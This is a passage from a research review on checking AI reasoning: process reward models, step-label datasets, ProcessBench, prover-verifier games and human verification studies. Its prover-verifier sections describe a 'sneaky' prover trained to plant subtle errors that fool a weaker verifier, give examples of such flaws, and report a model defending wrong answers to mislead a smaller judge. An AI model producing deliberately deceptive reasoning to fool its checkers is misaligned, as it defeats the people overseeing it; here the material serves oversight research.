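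| From worked solutions | Checker trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From worked solutions | Checker trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from worked solutions barely changed the share of wrong answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning. Training the checker on step labels instead of outcomes improved either measure by less than one percentage point. That difference is well within the measurement uncertainty, since the 4.4% error rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on whether an error had to be reported by both annotators or only one. The step labels also covered only 1,560 solutions.

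The checker trained on outcomes had apparently also learned to judge steps. Its scores agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where faulty reasoning can more often lead to a highly rated result.

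### The PRM800K labels

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Annotators could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

Most of the labelled solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest process reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution, so labelling it is especially informative. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on a random sample.

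The main test was whether a checker could pick a solution with the right answer from many candidates. On 234 recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 candidates each, the process reward model succeeded 72.9% of the time. An outcome reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, succeeded 63.8% of the time, and majority voting 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Lightman and colleagues trained small checkers on identical solutions and varied only the labels, which came from their large process reward model because human labels were too expensive. One set of checkers learned from step labels, another from whether the large model had found any wrong step, and a third from whether the final answer was right. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. All the checkers were trained on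 the same steps, so this gain came from the labels and not from splitting the solutions into steps. The test measured how well the checkers chose right answers, but not how well they located errors.

Choosing between solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, and another has three steps that score 0.99, 0.85 and 0.99. Multiplying the scores favours the shorter solution, 0.83 to 0.60, while taking the lowest score favours the longer one, 0.95 to 0.85. The product penalises length, and the minimum ignores how many steps are doubtful. The choice made little difference when Lightman and colleagues tested both methods on 500 problems with 1,860 candidate solutions each. Their model picked a right answer 78.2% of the time using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

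Developers can also use step scores as rewards when training the model that writes the solutions, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

### Labels without annotators

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that point several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

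soft label = rollouts that reach the right answer ÷ all rollouts,

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, otherwise 0.

Math-Shepherd labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight rollouts per step. It also tested the method against 160 hand-labelled steps from solutions to grade-school maths problems. Hard labels based on four rollouts were 86% accurate, but those based on more rollouts were less accurate.

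This happens because a rollout tests whether the right answer is still reachable, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, by luck or by correcting the mistake. At least one rollout will then reach the right answer 59% of the time with four rollouts and 83% with eight, and one success is enough to mark the wrong step as correct. In the Curie solution, a rollout might replace 1908 with 1911, the actual date of the second prize, and answer 44, so the wrong step would be labeled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to adjust the labels for this kind of recovery.

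Hard problems also cause the opposite mistake. If a model can finish the solution from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail 43% of the time, and the correct step will get a "wrong" label.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that "correct" labels based on few successful rollouts are the least reliable. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, however, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that requiring more successes made the trained checkers worse, perhaps because the stricter rule rejected more correct steps on hard problems.

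### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench directly tests whether a checker can name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions written by 12 models. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the right step and the share of correct solutions it accepts, so a checker that accepts everything scores 0.

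Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare sources of labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from rollouts, from a larger language model acting as judge, and from people (PRM800K). The rollout and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. Omni-MATH is the hardest of the four problem sets in ProcessBench:

| Source of labels | F1, grade-school problems | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | Average F1, all four sets |
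|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 12% | 54% | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 60.9 | 22% | 95% | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 30% | 86% | 56.5 |

Rollout labels gave the best results on easy problems but did badly on hard ones, where the checker missed errors and raised many false alarms. Human labels gave the best average results even though there were far fewer of them.

Judging the checkers only by the answers they choose would have hidden this. When each checker picked one of eight solutions, the one trained on rollouts chose a right answer 65.9% of the time and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. Neither beat a majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time. Many solutions in ProcessBench also reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues found such a step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems.

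Some process reward models seem to judge mainly the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four of them gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Multiplying step scores learned from rollouts also counts the same doubt repeatedly, because each score already estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly. For models trained on rollouts, using only the last score worked best.

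Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on the first error. The final models trained on this data scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. General models can match or beat these scores when only told to find the first error. In 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, but GPT-4o scored 61.9.

*PRMBench* (2025) covers more types of error, but the errors are artificial. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes how a language model inserted them into correct solutions and people verified the results. Pandit and colleagues wanted errors that strong models make on their own, so Hard2Verify uses 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad-level problems. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the median solution in Hard2Verify is about as long as the longest olympiad solution in ProcessBench.

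Scores fell sharply on Hard2Verify, which is a harder test than ProcessBench. The process reward model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 did best on Hard2Verify, at 69.7. The weaker checkers failed mainly by accepting nearly every step, including arguments that proved only a single case of a general claim.

A checker can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Pandit and colleagues had models label every step, then used the same labels to judge the whole solution and to find its first error. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 83.3 on whole solutions but only 57.8 on finding the first error. GPT-5 scored 89.5 and 75.7. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found the same problem with newer proofs. Models' scores dropped substantially when they had to explain and locate the error correctly as well as give the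 right verdict. Several models still accepted far too many flawed proofs.

### How often experts agree

Annotators agree well on the first wrong step when the final answer is wrong. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, two annotators chose the same step 92% of the time on problems that the model usually got wrong. This figure is somewhat inflated because only 21 of 91 candidates had qualified as annotators, and the researchers later removed the labels of four who often disagreed with others.

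Solutions with right answers were harder to judge. Annotators agreed in 87% of cases on whether the reasoning was sound, but because most of these solutions were sound, labelling at random in the same proportions would have produced about 80% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.915 for locating the first wrong step but only 0.34 for judging solutions with right answers. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, whereas a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle.

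Experts with doctoral-level mathematical skills also disagreed often when labelling solutions for ProcessBench, even though they had reference solutions. Three experts examined each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. ProcessBench dropped about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts gave the same label. Among the flawed solutions that remained, the first three experts had agreed on 67% of the solutions to grade-school problems but only 48% of those from Omni-MATH. For correct solutions, the figures were 96% and 80%.

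The first three experts agreed on slightly fewer than half of the solutions they labelled, including the discarded ones. ProcessBench therefore leaves out many of the solutions that people find hardest to judge, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining labels may be wrong. Lay readers would presumably agree less often than the experts.

### Do the boundaries help, or the labels?

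None of these experiments gave a checker the same solution with and without step boundaries, so they do not show how much the boundaries themselves help. Pandit and colleagues came closest. They asked 23 models to find the first error in a solution, using one prompt that asked directly for its location and another that asked for a verdict on every step. Judging every step raised the scores of 12 models and lowered those of 11. It helped six of the eight models that were best at finding errors directly, but only three of the ten weakest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while GPT-4.1's fell from 21.3 to 11.9.

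Hu and colleagues found the opposite with factual claims, where splitting generally helped weak checkers most. This may be because a weak checker can look up a small factual claim but may not understand a difficult proof step, even if it is clearly marked.

When gpt-oss-20B reasoned for longer, its score for judging individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts barely helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because the checker has to work through the steps in order, which repeated quick attempts can't replace.

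The evidence for step labels is stronger. Zhang and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model on ProcessBench by having it score each solution again after every step. That model, which had never been trained on step labels, scored 38.9. The model trained on PRM800K's step labels, about a tenth of the size, scored 56.5. This result and Lightman and colleagues' experiment on identical solutions suggest that step labels account for much of the gain in specialised checkers.

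Some recent methods train step checkers without such labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model reason about the steps of a solution, then rewards it only for its verdict on the whole solution. The model also gets better at judging individual steps, much as Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained checker did. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a checker on a general model's estimates of where the first error lies. But step labels seem valuable for locating errors. In the ProcessBench comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best model had learned from many step labels, while a model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

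Better prompts can also help. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller models judged whole proofs with balanced accuracy within about 10% of frontier models'. A set of prompts aimed at their typical mistakes let one of them, Qwen3.5-35B, match Gemini 3.1 Pro without further training.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, but *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applies step scores to medical notes written by a model. In one example, an invented treatment scored 0.0067 out of 1. The same note also omitted a planned MRI scan. No step contained that error, so the checker needed a separate score for completeness.

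## Did training for weak checkers help people under a time limit?

Another approach is to train the model that writes the solutions until a weak checker can judge them, whereas process labels improve the checker and leave the solutions unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2024, then gave the solutions to people who had 45 seconds to judge each one. People judged these solutions more accurately than those of a model trained only to reach right answers, but no more accurately than those the model wrote before either kind of training. The method kept the solutions as legible as before while the model's accuracy rose.

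### A game between a large model and a small one

The training is a game between two models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes solutions to math problems, and the verifier, which took about a thousandth as much computing power to pretrain, scores them. Anil and colleagues proposed such games in 2021 and tried them on toy tasks.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example problem in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. A helpful solution multiplies 3 by 3, then 9 by 5, and answers 45. A sneaky solution from the first round of training follows the same steps but calculates 5 times 9 as 36.

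Ideally, a verifier and prover would achieve both completeness, where every helpful solution is correct and the verifier accepts it, and soundness, where the verifier rejects every incorrect solution. No real model achieves this, so Kirchner and colleagues settled for a verifier that accepts most helpful solutions and resists provers with limited training in fooling it. Soundness also covers only deceivers of the same kind as the prover, so it doesn't guarantee that the verifier would resist a stronger model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that completeness confuses correctness with checkability, since a model can fail some problems and still give checkable solutions to the rest. Their version requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions.

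In each round, the verifier first trains on solutions with known final answers, learning to score correct ones above incorrect ones. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning and is prompted to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and is rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The next verifier trains on these solutions too, so a trick that worked in one round tends to stop working. Both models start each round from their original weights, and only the verifier's training data changes.

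To calculate the reward, the prover writes several solutions to one problem in one role. Let *V′* be a solution's verifier score minus the average score of the group. A solution fits the helpful role if its answer is right and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. Then

reward = *V′* if *V′* is above 0 and the solution fits the role,

reward = −*V′* if *V′* is above 0 and the solution does not fit the role,

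reward = −1 if *V′* is 0 or below.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that the verifier scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, an average of 0.5. If the top-scoring solution has a wrong answer and the other three are right, the rewards are −1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. Two correct solutions get a penalty because the verifier rated them less convincing than average. This pushes the prover towards solutions that a small model can follow, and may also be one reason accuracy suffers.

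Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, with a flat penalty for every solution that didn't fit its role, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones without checking any mathematics. They also prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness can both hold, but nothing guarantees that training real models will reach it.

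### Forty-five seconds per solution

The problems were grade-school word problems like those Uesato and colleagues used. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to reach the right answer. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

Rewarding a model for its final answer doesn't train it to keep its written solution readable, and the answer can be right even when the solution is invalid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems whose worked solutions they had lightly scrambled. On the hardest problems, these models were right about as often as models trained on clean solutions (60.1% against 58.0%), yet none of their written solutions passed a step-by-step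 check.

The human test compared solutions from the starting model, the correctness-only model and the helpful prover after successive rounds of training. Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors, excluded four who did no better than guessing, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training and worked for at most four hours, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. The researchers told them to judge the whole solution, overlook clumsy language and guess if time ran out, but did not tell them whether their judgements were correct.

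According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, and they took longer. Guessing would produce 50% errors in a balanced test, so their error rate on the starting model's solutions was probably no more than about a quarter. The effect was worst on problems that the model often got wrong, which users most need to check.

The game avoided this damage. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they did about as well as they had with the starting model's solutions.

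The helpful prover, though, gained only half as much accuracy from training as the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model, which implies that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall in accuracy a legibility tax.

Whether the gain in legibility justifies the loss of accuracy depends on how well people check. Suppose a user misjudges 20% of the game-trained model's solutions and 40% of the correctness-only model's, with the same rates for right and wrong solutions. These rates are invented but roughly fit OpenAI's description. From 100 game-trained solutions, the user accepts 48 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. From 100 correctness-only solutions, the user accepts 48 of the 80 correct ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Either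 way, the user accepts 56 answers, 86% of them right. If the user's error rates are 25% and 50%, the game-trained model does slightly better, and at 15% and 30% the correctness-only model does.

So a user who only wants right answers to problems like these might gain nothing from legibility training. The case for it is stronger when a model might be trying to mislead its user, because its good record on ordinary problems is then less reassuring.

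The test may have made the game look better than it was. The contractors judged the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training it at a less accurate but more legible point. A correctness-only model stopped at 60% accuracy might have been just as easy to judge as the game-trained model.

The scoring also relied on final answers. Contractors had to judge the whole solution, but Kirchner and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its answer was right, so a contractor who rejected one because of a wrong step would have been marked wrong. Puduppully and colleagues found that 31.6% of right answers to their hardest problems came with an invalid solution. In more than half of those solutions, the only error was using the wrong quantities. Right answers with invalid solutions were rare on problems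 like those in the training data, and Kirchner and colleagues used easy problems. But Uesato and colleagues found more of them from models that had learned only from final answers, so the scoring could have exaggerated how hard the correctness-only solutions were to judge.

### Flaws that became harder to see

The sneaky prover's early solutions were often nonsense. One answered a question about how many glasses of lemonade a seller had left with speculation about the seller's relatives. By the third round, a solution could be correct except for one step. In a problem about painting three rooms, the prover divided 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. Its solution therefore required four gallons instead of three, which raised each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

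In a sneaky answer to the Shawna problem, also from the third round, all the multiplication is correct. The prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A person who checks only the arithmetic will miss this error, because finding it requires comparing the step with the question.

Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions separately. The average rating rose over the rounds, but GPT-4 still rated the worst portion of each solution very low. A strong checker rating each portion separately could apparently still find the flaw, even when the rest of the solution was sound. They did not report how GPT-4 judged the same solutions whole, so this is not evidence that splitting improved detection.

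People seem to have found the flaws from later rounds harder to spot. The paper's abstract presents this as a finding, but it comes from a pilot study with design problems that Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Only ten contractors took part. They had a minute per solution instead of 45 seconds and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice would have raised their accuracy in later rounds and fatigue would have lowered it, so fatigue may explain part of the fall. Even in the later rounds, they labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly.

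The same pilot included a prover that earned reward only for convincing the verifier, whether its answer was right or wrong. Training this prover made the verifier somewhat harder to fool but did not significantly change how well people judged the solutions.

### How weak should the verifier be?

The main human test used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went much the same way with larger verifiers, up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but broke down when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. One solution to the Shawna problem from that run contained repeated promises to define "useful concepts", switched from ages to dollars, and gave the answer 385. Some verifiers are probably too weak to check anything, and training a prover to satisfy them does not reward it for making sense.

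Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. They add that poorly chosen training settings could explain the failures at both extremes of verifier size.

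Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers against verifiers from each round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Against one with a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fourth round. So a developer can't simply pick the weakest available model to stand in for a hurried person. Kim and Lee also tried a smaller verifier in a preliminary experiment and saw little improvement in legibility.

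Splitting may partly make up for a weaker verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared two ways for a verifier to grade answers during training, either as wholes or against a checklist. With a 20-billion-parameter verifier, the checklist led to a score of 84.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 3.4 points higher than grading whole answers. With a 120-billion-parameter verifier, grading whole answers did slightly better. These IFEval results fit the pattern Hu and colleagues saw in fact-checking, where weak checkers generally gained most from splitting. In *Soft-SVeRL*'s mathematics experiments, however, the checklist did better with both verifiers.

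### Did the steps make the difference?

Kirchner and colleagues' prompt asked for a detailed solution that explains every step, but it did not require a particular layout. The stepwise form emerged during training. The starting model solves the Shawna problem in two short sentences. After five rounds, the helpful prover writes that it will begin with Aliya's age, states it, works out Shawna's age and then her father's, and repeats the answer. This solution is longer and more uniformly worded, and it introduces each calculation separately.

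Any of these changes could have helped or hurt the contractors. The prompts also differed. The researchers showed the starting model two worked examples, one in paragraphs and one in bullet points, instead of the instruction to explain every step. The correctness-only solutions were also longer, used several methods and became incoherent.

The results therefore don't show that a stepwise layout makes errors easier to find. If anything, they give some reason to doubt it, because people judged the fuller solutions about as well as the starting model's, which were terser in OpenAI's example. Isolating the effect of layout would require a controlled comparison that presents the same reasoning in each layout.

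### Later tests with models as checkers

Nobody seems to have repeated the 45-second test, but several groups have studied parts of the experiment with models in place of people. Kim and Lee reproduced the game on similar problems with open models and found a larger accuracy penalty. Training for correctness alone raised accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, while the game raised it to only 22.3%, about a quarter of the gain. They changed several details of the method, partly to speed up training, so the penalty may depend heavily on the setup. They suggest it may have arisen because the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Using a separate model to rewrite finished solutions avoided nearly all of the penalty.

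Correctness-only training can also make reasoning harder to check outside grade-school mathematics. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 varied reasoning tasks. They removed the answer from each piece of reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer from the rest, once with the original question and once without. If the two attempts agreed, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Training lowered the share of reasoning that counted as sufficient on 17 of the 40 tasks. On one task, which involves mirroring and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

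When Yu and colleagues added the measure to the reward, sufficiency rose without loss of accuracy. That is encouraging, but their setup was easier than OpenAI's. GPT-4o-mini is a strong checker for such a small model, there was no sneaky prover to fool it, and reasoning can count as sufficient even when it skips necessary steps.

More accurate models also tend to write reasoning that is less useful to weak models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weak models growing portions of the reasoning of 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. The rank correlation between a strong model's accuracy and its usefulness to weak models was −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came 11th for usefulness. There are large exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came first for usefulness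 and third for accuracy.

Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak models to judge whether complete solutions were correct. On competition mathematics, the weak models judged more accurately when the solutions came from models whose reasoning they had found useful. On logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, they rejected correct solutions less often but did not find more errors. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Clear reasoning can't supply the background knowledge that a checker needs to recognise a false scientific claim. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses a similar test in training, rewarding a model when another model can finish the problem from the first model's partial reasoning.

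Two papers adapt the game to other tasks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) generalises it to several provers and verifiers that exchange messages, and uses programs and their specifications as an example. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies a related game to classification. A helpful prover and a hostile one each select concepts instead of writing solutions, and the verifier can decline to choose a class.

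Developers can also ask for checkable answers without special training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) prompts the prover to break its reasoning into atomic claims and defend any claim that the verifier challenges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tested how well a verifier resists deception in exchanges of up to 12 rounds on graduate-level science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it in 12 of 198 runs. Haiku accepted it in 18 of 198 runs when Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. These runs used only deliberately wrong answers, so they didn't measure how often Haiku rejects correct ones. Sonnet also had not been trained against Haiku, whereas OpenAI's sneaky prover had been trained against its verifier.

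## Do people find more errors when solutions are laid out in steps?

Laying out solutions in steps may help people find more errors, but the studies that come closest to testing this changed more than the steps. Students found more mistakes in maths solutions when an interactive page replaced plain text, and programmers repaired more faulty programs after a model had divided the code into functions. Highlighting the key facts in an answer made readers faster but worse at noticing errors. Unlike OpenAI's 45-second test, these experiments changed how the solutions looked while keeping their content roughly constant.

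### Four layouts of the same solutions

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four whose answers were suspiciously fast or slow, leaving 125. Each student judged whether ten solutions to grade-school word problems, all in the same layout, were correct. If a solution was wrong, the student also had to name the faulty step. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a bad unit conversion.

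So that the content stayed the same in every layout, a language model first tagged the facts, steps, formulas and calculations in each solution, and a model then put the tagged content into one of four templates. In one problem, the task is to find the area of a bathroom floor ten six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The plain version would work out the width, length and area in successive paragraphs. A second layout shows one step at a time, with buttons to go forwards and back. The pseudo-code layout turns each step into a line that sets a variable, such as the width. The graph shows each quantity as a box, with calculations connecting the boxes.

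| Layout | Correct verdicts | Wrong step named | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive layouts beat plain text by statistically significant margins on both kinds of accuracy. Verdict accuracy did not differ significantly among the three, so the graph layout may have ranked first by chance.

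The experiment compares steps in plain text with steps in interactive layouts, so it does not test steps against continuous prose. The interactive layouts also put the problem and the solution side by side, added a short summary of the known quantities, and gave each variable its own colour. Any of these could have produced the gain. Revealing one step at a time was probably not essential, since the pseudo-code layout did without it and scored about as well as the layout built around it.

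The mix of solutions also makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked them all "incorrect" without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any layout. A layout that only made students more suspicious would therefore have looked like an improvement.

Even so, some of the gain must come from catching more errors. Students with plain text made an average of 2.65 mistakes in ten verdicts. Each student saw only one correct solution, so at most one of these mistakes could be a false alarm, which means they missed between 18% and 29% of the flawed solutions. By the same reasoning, students with the graph missed between 5% and 16%, a range that doesn't overlap with the first. Suspicion alone also can't explain why students with the graph were better at naming the wrong step, since guessing among four to seven steps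 would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

Almost nothing is known about whether laying solutions out in steps leads people to reject more correct ones. Each of the 125 students checked only one correct solution, which gave about 31 checks per layout, too few to measure anything but a very large difference. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between correct and incorrect solutions. They explain that a balanced test covering all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they thought too tiring.

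The reported statistics also seem to contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues give the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for correct verdicts, for identifying the faulty step and for time. H measures how much the ranked scores of the four groups differ, and three outcomes would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places. At least two of the three are probably copying errors. The result for time is especially odd because the follow-up tests found no significant difference in time between any two layouts. The follow-up tests for accuracy do have different values for each outcome, so the main finding may well still hold after a correction.

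The difference between layouts was not significant for any single error type. Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit is general, but each student saw only one error of each type, so the test could easily have missed real differences. For example, a graph could help students a lot in finding a wrong operator and not at all in finding a missing step.

These students were also not very weak checkers. They had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, the problems were for children, and they had no time limit. The experiment is decent evidence that a richer presentation helps unhurried readers find errors in reasoning they already understand.

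### Splitting programs for repair

The benefit was larger on a harder task. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 30 Python programmers to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international informatics olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones.

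The original programs were mostly single blocks of code. Splitting turned each into several functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and added a description of each function. Software confirmed that the split program gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases. If eight attempts at splitting failed this check, the programmers received the original. The check, which has no equivalent for a biography, made it unlikely that splitting would fix a bug or introduce a new one unnoticed.

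On 30 test problems, splitting the programs raised the number that non-experts fully repaired from nine (30%) to 19 (63.3%), and the number that experts repaired from 17 (56.7%) to 27 (90%). Non-experts with split programs did slightly better than experts without them. Non-experts also worked faster with split programs, taking 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of tests passed.

The splits came from a model that had learned from earlier repairs. Wen and colleagues first had people repair programs that models had split in different ways, and scored each split by its assistive value:

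assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests the program passes at time *t*) d*t*.

If a program passes 40% of its tests for the first 10 minutes of a 30-minute session and all of them for the last 20, the value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24, out of a possible 30. The programmers also wrote down what had helped or hindered them. GPT-4 then criticised, revised and ranked new splits, using five pairs of better and worse splits, with these comments, as examples.

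Some of the resulting splits showed what a program had missed. In one program, GPT-4 put two special cases, zero piles and equal piles, into separate functions. Seeing the two side by side, people quickly realised that a third case was missing. In another, one function toggled all the doors in a puzzle by calling a second function that toggled a single door. This showed that the program treated each door independently, although the doors affected each other. Splitting can therefore expose a missing piece or a bad link between pieces, as well as an error inside a piece, at least when the reader can see all the pieces together.

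How the program was split mattered more than the number of pieces. Wen and colleagues also tried a mechanical rule that moved every loop and if-statement into its own function. This produced the most functions and the simplest ones, but didn't help people much. GPT-4 described these functions too, so the descriptions alone probably don't explain why the learned splits helped.

The experiment tested how well programmers repair errors rather than how well they detect them. Every program was faulty and the programmers' job was to debug it, so nobody could wrongly reject a correct program. They could also run the code to see whether a change worked, a test that isn't available to someone reading a chatbot's legal advice. Wen and colleagues add that they did not study the subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

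Persistence may also have affected the repair rates. Programmers could stop once they had spent more than 30 minutes on a program, but many continued for over an hour. They may have been more willing to keep going if a split program seemed more manageable. That would be a benefit of splitting, but it wouldn't help a checker with a fixed amount of time.

Splitting made little difference on easy problems, which took non-experts less than 25 minutes, and a large difference on hard ones, which took more than 40. This is plausible because a short program is easy to understand as a whole. But the contrast may be exaggerated if those times came from repairs of the unsplit programs. Some problems would then count as hard only because one programmer happened to be slow, and a second attempt would tend to go better with or without splitting.

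Wen and colleagues tested error detection with models as checkers. GPT-4's accuracy in judging its own programs rose from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another when the programs were split. But more than 80% of the programs in the first set and more than 90% in the second were faulty, so a checker that rejected every program would have been much more accurate. Without figures for false alarms, it's unclear whether GPT-4 got better at telling good programs from bad ones or just rejected more programs.

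### Faster checking, more missed errors

The interactive maths pages added colour among other features, and a separate experiment tested something close to colour by itself. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced highlighted chain of thought, in which a model repeats the question with its key facts marked and then marks the same facts where they appear in the answer. The reader sees both sets of marks as coloured highlights.

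Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 highlighted answers, half of them wrong, to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, and made plain versions by removing the highlights. This controlled the wording of the answers more strictly than the other experiments did. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers with or without highlights. They had at most two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

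| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |

Readers of highlighted answers took about a quarter less time and marked fewer correct answers as wrong. But they missed 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for readers of plain text. Their balanced accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 75.5% for plain text.

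Whether highlights improve overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If *m* is the share of right answers, then

overall accuracy = *m* × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − *m*) × (share of wrong answers caught).

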